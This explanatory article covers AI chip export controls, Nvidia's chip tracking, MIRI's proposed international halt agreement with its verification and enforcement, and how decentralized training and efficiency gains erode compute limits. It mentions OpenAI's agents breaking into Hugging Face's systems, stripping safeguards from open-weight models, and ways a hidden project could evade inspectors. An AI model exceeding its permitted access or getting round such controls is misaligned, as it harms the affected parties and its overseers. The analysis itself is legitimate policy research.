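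House and Senate negotiators were still working on the final text after Thanksgiving. On 3 December, Congress was still considering the chip bills, and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* quotes an advocate of AI regulation who put the chance of at least a couple passing as high as 65%.

### From tracking chips to licensing them

Nvidia acted before Congress did, announcing on 30 November, three days before Huang testified in public, that it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies which chips a customer has and where they are, and the Commerce Department can use the results in audits. Nvidia will also check some sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

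Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. This shows that tracking can work outside a laboratory, but those chips probably make up no more than 1% or 2% of the world's AI computing capacity. Unlike smugglers, most of the companies using the tool so far had no reason to resist it, since Nvidia introduced it as a way for customers to monitor their own equipment. Nvidia also chooses which companies have to use the tool and has an interest in avoiding stricter legislation, so outside auditors should be able to check the results.

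Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with each chip verifying its licence before it connects. Unlike the Chip Security Act, this could stop a diverted chip from working, at least until someone defeated the check. It would also extend control beyond exports to the use of chips after sale, which is much closer to what a halt would need.

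Secure licensing still needs research, so Foster's bill would be more useful if it first funded prototypes and independent attacks on them, and made licensing compulsory only after the prototypes had withstood those attacks.

### Have the controls slowed China?

The controls have probably limited Chinese companies' access to computing power, though by how much is very uncertain. The largest released Chinese models were trained with about a twenty-fifth of the compute used for Grok 4, or two years of growth at the fivefold annual rate given earlier. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. Chinese companies would also have had little reason to pay smugglers or rent chips in Malaysia if they could get enough good ones at home.

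This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the controls, because American developers have also had more money to spend and large cloud companies to supply them. Liang had an interest in seeing the controls lifted, although his account fits with the smuggling. The shortage of compute has not produced an equally large gap in ability. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, seem to trail American models by months rather than years.

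The opposing argument is that the controls have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia now sells almost nothing to Chinese data centres, so buyers who once preferred its chips have to turn to Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Those buyers bring revenue, and their engineers help fix the suppliers' software. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025.

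Huawei had obtained more than 2 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, which TSMC made for intermediaries before the scheme was discovered. Some of Huawei's later shipments may therefore reflect an earlier failure of the controls instead of growth in Chinese manufacturing, so they are not proof that China is escaping the controls faster than officials expected. The November rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to use foreign factories this way.

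Huawei's output is also still small. The Voronoi figures given earlier imply that the five main suppliers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in that quarter, with about 3% coming from Huawei. At that rate, Huawei would need more than a year and a half to ship the equivalent of the nearly 880,000 chips that Washington approved for China.

Controls can increase China's domestic chip production while reducing its total compute, so both sides of this argument can be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without controls China would have bought 1,000 units of foreign compute a year and made 100 at home. With controls, it buys 300 and makes 250. Domestic production is two and a half times what it would have been, but China has half as much compute in total. If the domestic industry then grows quickly enough, the controls could eventually leave China with more compute than it would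 otherwise have had. Nobody knows the real numbers for a world without controls.

Chinese policy makes the comparison even harder. Beijing set up a large national fund for chipmaking in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend data-centre chip in 2019, so the push for self-sufficiency began well before the 2022 rules. China's reluctance to buy the H20 suggests that it would have favoured domestic chips to some extent even without the controls. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment have also held domestic producers back, while restrictions on finished chips have sent customers to them, so a combined estimate of the effect of export controls could easily obscure these opposing effects.

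### A lead is easier to protect than a halt

A country trying to stay ahead in AI can tolerate a lot of smuggling. If smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, American companies still had far more. But 140,000 H100s would be enough for nearly four training runs of 10^26 FLOP, so the same amount of smuggling could defeat a ban on runs of that size. This somewhat overstates the risk, because smuggled chips go to many different buyers, who would have to combine tens of thousands of them in one cluster. Still, a government enforcing the ban would need to find large groups of missing chips within months, and the Megaspeed investigation took years.

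A halt to AI development would also have to apply to whoever is ahead. American export controls have never limited how much compute OpenAI or Anthropic may use at home, and they give the United States no practice in stopping its own companies. They have left the largest clusters with the companies they restrain least. If the most dangerous system is likely to come from whoever is ahead, these controls could fail to address the greatest danger.

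The political record is also discouraging. The US government allowed sales of the H200 in exchange for a share of the proceeds, and delayed blacklistings to protect its relations with China. These choices may have been reasonable for a government weighing trade, diplomacy and a technological lead, but a safety limit is weak if officials can trade it away in the next negotiation. They might be less willing to bargain if they thought the chips could help cause a catastrophe that would also reach the United States.

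In another respect, the record may make a halt look harder to enforce than it would be. China has strong reason to evade rules that exist to keep it behind. It would have less reason to evade limits that it had helped to write and that also bound American developers, though either side might still cheat if it thought the other was cheating. The export controls have shown that one government acting against a rival's wishes can cut official sales to almost nothing while chips keep arriving by other routes, but they haven't tested what the two governments could do together.

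## How could states use control of chips to halt dangerous training?

Export controls let one government deny chips to another, but to halt dangerous training, governments that distrust each other would have to accept the same limits. Each would want proof that the others were complying. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 tools that could help, from tracking chip shipments to protecting whistleblowers. All three researchers work at MIRI, which wants a halt, but governments that only wanted to be able to halt training later would need many of the same tools.

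### What a halt has to stop

Barnett and colleagues say that authorities may need to restrict training, inference, and post-training (further training of a finished model). They treat the spread of models as a separate problem. Before anyone has trained a dangerous model, it may be enough to stop large training runs. Once such a model exists, authorities also have to control inference, because the model can do harm wherever it runs.

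The table below lists some of the main tools. The readiness grades come from Barnett and colleagues, and the middle column follows from how each tool works.

| Tool | What it can stop | Technological readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training compute | Training and post-training | High |
| Chips that can only do inference efficiently | Training and post-training | Medium |
| Limits or shut-offs at data centres | Any use of the chips there | High |
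| Controls built into chips | Training, inference or both | Low |
| Limits on publishing weights | Spread | High |
| Protection of weights against theft | Spread | Medium |
| Models that resist further training | Post-training by anyone who gets the weights | Low |

Of the 35 tools, 15 get the top grade, which means only that they face no technological hurdle. These include espionage and shutting down a chip factory in a way that other countries can verify. Barnett and colleagues call their assessments preliminary, and find that most plans for a halt also depend on tools with the lowest grade.

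They also consider emergencies in which a dangerous system is already running. Turning it off is fairly simple technically if it runs only in data centres, but they don't know whether anyone could shut it down once it has spread to personal computers. They suggest studying methods such as cutting off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. Either would also hurt people who had nothing to do with the system, which is a good reason to act while it still depends on large data centres.

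### The MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest plan for a halt. It defines superintelligence as AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues say they are not policymakers and that many of their numbers are best guesses.

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join over time. The two would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only when all its members agreed. A technical body would set detailed rules and coordinate inspections, but either power could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced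 chips but probably could not join as a state. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections.

The limits on training would be far below today's frontier:

| Size of run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, on site |
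| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exception |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, which is a hundredth of the example run above and a five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. OpenAI could not repeat its training of gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. For runs in the middle band, developers would have to show inspectors their code and data and use only methods on an approved list. MIRI argues that the limits should be this low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take.

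People could still use existing models, including those above the limit, and remove their safeguards. The attack on filtered models described earlier took 17 hours on two chips, or at most about 10^20 operations, a hundredth of the amount that would require approval. The agreement could therefore prevent the training of more capable models, but it would do little about misuse of the open-weight models people already have.

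### Moving the chips into view

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners. The owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

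Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They assume 50% utilisation and low-precision arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's speed. Under the assumptions used earlier, which give a slower speed, it would take more than five years. Someone could try to cheat by linking many small clusters, so the draft counts linked chips as one cluster and bans research into training across scattered sites.

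The limit would also affect inference. Kimi K3 needs at least 20 H100s just to hold its weights, so anyone using H100s could run it only at a declared site. But gpt-oss-120b fits on one chip, so people could still run it without inspectors knowing.

Countries would have 120 days to find their clusters, move them and submit a register with locations and serial numbers. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction, because otherwise an owner could report chips as scrapped and repair them elsewhere.

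Monitors would track new processors and high-bandwidth memory from the factory through packaging and assembly to the site where the chips were installed. A factory whose output they couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to outsiders. So China could gain fairly free access to Nvidia's best chips by accepting inspectors, and the United States would have to give up much of the policy it has followed since 2022.

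### Watching what the chips do

At declared sites, inspectors would need to tell training from inference. They could use methods described above, such as slowing the links between chips, measuring power and network traffic, and repeating some of the declared computations. They could also install cameras. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

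Checks at military and intelligence sites would be less intrusive, with more automation and fewer foreign visitors. Probably neither power would sign without this concession, but a government that wanted to cheat would likely choose such a site.

The draft also bans research that could make the limits obsolete. The ban covers better ways of training general-purpose models, more efficient AI chips and forms of AI that don't rely on machine learning. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue. Scher and colleagues think limits on compute would fail within a few years without it, because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires.

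A ban on research is much harder to verify than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. But a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers could escape notice, according to the draft's commentary. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as a centre founded in 1994 did with Soviet nuclear scientists.

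### What happens to violators

A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation didn't settle the matter, the council could approve a challenge inspection, and the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours. The council could also demand tighter monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.

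If that failed, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These range from cyberattacks and chip seizures to military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat was gone, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

Under these rules, China and the United States could each veto an inspection on its own territory, which is a serious weakness. A challenge inspection needs the agreement of every council member, and the inspected country has to accept the inspectors. The unanimity requirement would apparently also let either country block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The procedure could work well against smaller countries, but with each other the two powers would have to rely on their own intelligence services and on threats.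 Letting each order a limited number of inspections of the other would be a clear improvement, if both would accept it.

### What would have to exist on the first day

Chip controls that could resist a state's efforts to bypass them are still years away, so a halt that started soon would depend on people and paperwork.

Both governments would need trained inspectors ready to enter data centres, and laws that let them demand records from chip sellers and owners. The US government might have to compensate owners if it took their chips. The technical body would need staff and a list of approved training methods, or every medium-sized run would have to wait. Declared sites would need enough space and power for the chips arriving from elsewhere.

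Each side would also want its own estimate of the other's chips before the agreement began, to compare with the first register. This estimate is the slowest part to prepare, and a government can start on it alone and unannounced by collecting sales records and watching construction sites.

Any chips that inspectors couldn't yet check would have to be off. On the first day that might include a large share of the world's AI chips, and the companies that depend on them would press for exceptions. A staged start would ease this problem. Scher and colleagues suggest, for example, that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents be declared within ten days and those with more than 10,000 within the next thirty. They point out that the delay would also give cheaters more time to hide chips.

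### Verification without trust

Under the draft, each government would gather its own evidence. The technical body would give both powers everything it learned, so that neither had to rely on the body's summaries. Members would also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide sites from those satellites, a promise the United States and the Soviet Union made in several arms treaties.

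No single method of finding data centres would be enough, but the methods fail in different ways. Satellites and power data can reveal large sites, but someone could hide a data centre inside a plant that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter, so inspectors might have to visit every plant of that kind.

Inspectors could also look for undeclared chips by comparing a sample of sales records with the register, because even a secret government project has probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. Smuggled chips are the obvious gap in this method. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s to China.

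Insiders are the best source of information on small sites. A secret data centre needs technicians, suppliers and researchers, some of whom may be frightened by what they are building. The draft would protect those who report it from punishment and offer them and their families asylum. This would help less in some countries than in others. A Chinese engineer, for example, would have to trust a foreign promise of asylum while her relatives were still in China.

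Much of this has been routine in other fields for decades. International nuclear inspectors monitor more than 700 facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But they look for materials with few other uses, while AI inspectors would have to tell permitted computing from forbidden computing on the same chips.

### How large could a hidden programme be?

Scher and colleagues estimated how soon authorities could find clusters of different sizes, and how quickly each could complete a forbidden run:

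| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When authorities would register it | Value of satellites for foreign verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | Just over a day | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Little |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Little |

The smaller clusters are expected to be registered at about the time their owners could finish a forbidden run. The table also shows that the 120-day deadline is unrealistic for the smallest clusters, since the same team expects registering them to take until the second year.

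These dates assume that the local authorities are really looking. A project hidden by the government itself would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think foreign intelligence services could probably find a site with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to detect. They want the agreement to succeed, and nobody has tested their estimates against a state that was trying to hide a site.

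Suppose a government kept 10,000 H100s hidden for a year. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would draw about 14 megawatts, and at 35% utilisation they would complete about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. That is a hundred times the limit, but only about a fifth of the compute used for Grok 4, a model already trained without catastrophe. To match Grok 4 within a year, the government would need about 45,000 H100s and 63 megawatts, which would be much harder to conceal.

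So the agreement could probably stop a secret project from overtaking today's largest training runs, even though it couldn't stop every violation of its own limit. The best argument for setting the limit so low is that a violator would have to exceed it many times over before surpassing those runs, which gives the other parties time to notice.

The margin depends on how far AI has advanced when the halt begins. A hidden project would need fewer chips if it had better training methods or a stolen copy of a frontier model to build on. If the halt came only after someone had trained a dangerous model, 10,000 hidden chips would pose a different danger, because they could run many copies of it.

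### Objections to a halt

In the version they presented at a conference in 2026, Scher and colleagues accept that the halt would give up useful AI and the United States' lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. But they think racing towards superintelligence is worse.

Countries that stay out of a halt could undermine it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, others might catch up in a couple of years. They expect other countries to join once those countries understand the risks and conclude that they have to cooperate, with access to AI chips and other benefits as further incentives. This seems plausible for countries without a chip industry, which would give up very little, but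 less so for a country that already has many chips and believes its rivals have stopped.

Others object that the halt has no clear end. The agreement would last indefinitely, with a review every three years. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once researchers had spent several years successfully solving problems in making AI do what people intend, experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence, and there was strong protection against misuse. They leave the details to future leaders, which is reasonable since nobody knows what the evidence will look like. But lifting the halt would need the consent of every council member, so any member that benefited from it could keep it in place. The ban on research might also slow the safety work needed to end the halt, because some of that work requires experiments on capable models. The draft lets the technical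 body make exceptions for safety evaluations, and a wider exception for closely supervised safety research would help.

Leaving the agreement would be harder than joining it. A country would have to give a year's notice and then hand over or disable its large clusters, and it could still face attack if it resumed forbidden work. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions, as the draft's commentary notes. Either of the two powers could probably leave and develop forbidden AI despite sanctions too, and neither could count on the other to follow the exit rules.

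The provision for military force is the most dangerous part of the draft. Scher and colleagues argue that governments already attack threatening programmes, and that written rules would make such attacks rarer and more limited. They cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. A promise not to retaliate would mean little to a nuclear power whose data centre had just been bombed, so force is hardly a usable way to enforce the agreement among its largest members.

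Finally, neither government is close to wanting any of this. MIRI's *Summary* replies that political will often seems absent until a crisis or a shift in public opinion suddenly produces it. MIRI imagines governments moving toward the draft in stages, first sharing limited information, then warning each other of major training runs, and then negotiating limits while jointly testing ways to verify them. Abecassis compares the agreement to a defensive alliance and cites former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate, but only when they agree on the threat, and many officials in both countries still see the other country as the main danger.

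### Stopping chip production, or threatening sabotage

Governments could avoid some of these difficulties by pausing production of new AI chips, another plan that Barnett and colleagues describe. Only dozens of advanced factories make the chips, and rivals can check fairly easily whether a factory is running. Inspectors wouldn't have to work out what anybody was computing. But the pause wouldn't affect chips already in use, so it has to start before the world has enough of them to train a dangerous system. It would also restrict harmless uses of AI as much as dangerous ones.

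A very different plan needs no agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that could upset the balance of power. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They would also use export controls and better protection of model weights to keep powerful AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

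An advantage of deterrence is that a government can start it without its rival's consent. But the government would still need to find its target, and would face the same difficulty with hidden sites, without registers or inspectors to help. Because a large data centre is an easier target than a project spread over several secret sites, the threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to build the kind of sites that verification can't find.

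Without an agreed limit, each side would also have to guess which projects the other would attack. An ordinary fault at a data centre might look like sabotage. Under the MIRI agreement, a suspicious government could at least demand an explanation within five days. Sabotage also mostly just delays a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built together, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, yet both countries still bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

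The two plans overlap more than they seem to. Scher and colleagues want chips in declared sites partly because those sites would be easier to watch and, in a crisis, to strike. Both plans ultimately rely on the threat of attack, but the agreement would give governments several other options to try before attacking.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Some leaders of AI companies have called for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need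 to slow down together.

A slower pace is easier to accept than a halt because companies keep working and customers keep getting better models. Evaluators inside a company might also have noticed sooner that OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face. But evaluators can see only what happens in companies that let them in, and they can't stop a training run unless somebody gives them that power.

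Slowing the growth of training compute may also gain less time than hoped. If developers increased training compute twofold each year instead of fivefold, a hundredfold increase would take 6.6 years instead of 2.9. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. When this is included, the same slowdown would delay a hundredfold gain in effective compute from 1.7 years to only 2.6. That might be enough for someone who thinks safety researchers need one more year, but it would not be enough for MIRI, which thinks they need decades.

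A slowdown between countries would need much of the same verification as a halt. China would have to count chips and check large training runs to confirm that American companies had slowed down. The evaluators could be a useful start, since governments could later send their own inspectors into the same companies.

### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

The United States and China have barely begun to cooperate on AI. In 2024 they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

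An incident channel would be useful if, for instance, one country's AI agents accidentally broke into the other's systems, as OpenAI's did with Hugging Face. Officials could explain what had happened before anyone treated it as an attack. But neither the channel nor the dialogue limits training or requires anyone to declare chips. The day after the announcement, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

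An early stage of MIRI's path to an agreement includes both direct lines between senior officials and confidential yearly reports on the location and capacity of data centres. The reports would be a sensible next topic for the dialogue, because satellites already reveal most of the largest sites, so neither side would give away much by listing them. Each could then compare the other's list with its own intelligence and find out how well verification works before anything important depended on it.

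## How quickly does control of chips lose its effect?

Lists of data centres, like the ones the United States and China could exchange, are useful against dangerous training only while such training needs a large data centre. Every year, better methods reduce the computing power this training needs. Developers are also learning to spread training over many sites, to copy abilities from stronger models, and to improve a finished model's results by letting it compute for longer.

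### How fast do methods improve?

Researchers usually measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same level of ability. Their estimates range from about 3 to about 60 times less, largely because researchers measure different things.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the lowest estimate. It uses more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predict the text in two standard collections. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months, so it fell to roughly a third each year. This estimate covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out gains from post-training.

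Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked at broader abilities. They put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that a model's ability depends on its training compute and on the quality of its methods:

ability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is the average across three families of Llama models, each trained by the same recipe at several sizes. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the estimate of k comes from only twelve models. Using one family gives a yearly factor of 4, using another gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

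The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks how the least compute used to reach each of several scores on a general index of AI ability fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across those scores was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60. These rates are for catching up with results a developer has already achieved, and they include the effects of post-training and any help from stronger models. The post's overall estimate for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

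The estimate of 60 times a year is uncertain. The rate at individual scores ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, and the average depends on weights the author chose by judgement. Because the method uses the model with the lowest estimated compute at each score, a single underestimate can set the trend. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the tests. A critic who raised several of these problems in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* still agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catching up, and forecast that the compute needed to reach a given score on the same index would fall about 13-fold over the next year.

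A figure well above 3 is therefore more suitable for estimating how soon others could reproduce a dangerous model. The lower estimates better indicate how much new ability the leading developers would gain if their compute stayed fixed. None of these estimates is precise. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data. If so, the MIRI agreement's ban on algorithms research would also have to cover work on data.

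Progress may also come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A regulator who planned for a smooth decline in compute needs would have had little warning of this drop.

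### The example run, two years later

The 10^26 FLOP run described at the beginning needs about 37,000 chips for 90 days. If developers wanted only the same ability, they would need fewer chips each year:

| Years from now | Chips at 3 times a year | Power | Chips at 6 times a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37,000 | 51 MW | 37,000 | 51 MW |
| 1 | 12,300 | 17 MW | 6,200 | 9 MW |
| 2 | 4,100 | 6 MW | 1,000 | 1.4 MW |
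| 3 | 1,400 | 2 MW | 170 | 0.2 MW |

Scher and colleagues estimate that finding a hidden cluster becomes uncertain at about 1,000 H100s and quite difficult below 100. If the number of chips needed for the run falls by a factor of 3 each year, it reaches 1,000 after a little over three years and 100 after more than five. If it falls by a factor of 6, it reaches 1,000 after two years and 100 after a little over three. At MIRI's central rate of 20, about 90 chips would be enough after two years, though the rate is too uncertain to extend that far with much confidence.

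The run also gets cheaper because each dollar buys more computing, about 1.3 times more each year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If rental prices fell at the same rate, the $440 million run would cost about $29 million after two years at the slower rate of algorithmic progress and about $7 million at the faster one. The same report notes that AI systems may automate much of the research behind better methods, which would make estimates based on past progress too low.

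### Training over many sites

Inspectors look for big clusters because the chips in a conventional training run constantly exchange updates, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for these exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights in the usual way would take about 5,000 years over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second.

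Exchanging updates less often, as in the INTELLECT-1 training run, and compressing them partly avoids the problem. This reduces quality somewhat, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute, according to Epoch AI, and a naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute for the same result.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind so far, according to its developers. Anyone with suitable hardware, normally at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, could join. The resulting model has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. It did about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, released in 2023, scoring slightly higher on some tests and lower on others. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23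 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

Home computers can contribute too, on a smaller scale. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-weight model in 40 days, using about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. No participant held all the weights, so an authority that raided one of them would not have found the complete model.

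Epoch AI found that training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that organisers could gather enough chips this decade. Comparing today's networks with the largest volunteer computing project and the Bitcoin network, it concludes that they could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The low end would allow a run of roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest released Chinese models. Neither 2026 run exceeds the range that Epoch AI gave in December 2025 for the biggest runs, so they are not evidence that the rapid growth is continuing.

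Large companies have a different reason to spread training out: few places can supply several gigawatts of power. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that splitting a run among largely independent clusters gave results comparable to ordinary training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers used the method to train a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a far larger run across a dozen sites, but expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

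This kind of spreading is a smaller problem for a halt, because a dozen huge data centres are about as visible as one. Networks of many small sites, each below the size that must be declared, are harder to deal with. For now, they can't reach the frontier, but they can already train models in the range where the MIRI agreement would require on-site inspectors, and it is unclear where those inspectors would go.

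### Copying from stronger models

Catching up is faster than leading partly because developers can distill from a stronger model. The student model's training FLOP doesn't include the compute that went into the stronger model, its teacher. A regulator who looked only at the student's small training run might expect a weak model.

It is unclear how much of the catching up comes from distillation. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate. MIRI's post included them, reasonably, because existing models will in practice help to train later ones. According to the post, adding distilled models barely changes Ho and colleagues' results. But developers often don't reveal whether they distilled a model, so neither approach cleanly separates distilled models from the rest.

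The effect of a halt on frontier training depends a good deal on how followers catch up. If they rely mostly on better methods of their own, they could eventually match a new dangerous model without access to it, and even pass today's frontier. If they rely mostly on distillation, they need a stronger model to learn from, and a halt would stop new ones from appearing. Followers could still copy existing models, but developers of hosted models can make this harder by watching for customers who send suspiciously large numbers of questions.

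### More computing after training

Since late 2024, leading developers have relied heavily on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models can do better on a hard task just by using more inference compute. Ho and colleagues found that every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and their study was a reasoning model.

A limit on training FLOP doesn't count the computation a trained model does when it works on a problem. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each token and a million tokens for one problem. At two operations per weight per token, that takes about 2 × 10^17 operations, or 1/50,000 of the 10^22 FLOP threshold at which the MIRI agreement requires approval for training. A user could repeat this for thousands of problems without coming near that threshold.

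People disagree about how much the cost of inference limits users. MIRI's post argues that this cost is usually small compared with what a criminal group could spend, and cites a study in which models produced working cyberattack code for about $24 per success. A critic in the comments replied that costs matter for the hardest tasks models can manage. Both seem right, since a single attack may be cheap, but running thousands of capable agents for months still takes a lot of chips.

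Inference is also becoming part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from attempts that separate machines can generate with little communication between them. In INTELLECT-2, a project with more than 800 contributors over the internet, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model, according to Epoch AI. As developers spend more on this stage, more of their training will be suited to chips in scattered locations.

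### What a FLOP threshold can tell a regulator

These trends all weaken the connection between a model's training compute and what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 but which does better on a range of tests. A rule that became stricter as training compute increased would have been stricter for GPT-4.5, even though it is the less capable model.

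Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made roughly this argument in 2024, calling compute thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year, but only as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely. Thresholds are better used this way, because a developer can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts, when there is no model to test yet. The filter will miss some dangerous models, so regulators also need tests that apply to small models.

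The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. If regulators want to examine only the leading developers, they will have to raise that threshold as ordinary companies pass it. But a compute limit meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach would have to be lowered over time, because the ability takes less compute to develop every year.

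### Do the largest chip owners stay ahead?

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that better efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that everyone gets more performance from the same budget. Developers with the most compute also benefit from the performance effect, so they usually reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones. Overseeing a few large developers would therefore address the worst risks "at least for a time". Governments and developers could use that time to test the new models and prepare defences before the abilities spread.

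If everyone improved their methods at the same rate, the length of the head start would depend on how much less compute the follower has:

delay in years = ln(leader's compute / follower's compute) / ln(yearly efficiency gain)

A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would be 4.2 years behind at a rate of 3 times a year, 2.6 years behind at 6 times a year, and 1.5 years behind at 20 times a year.

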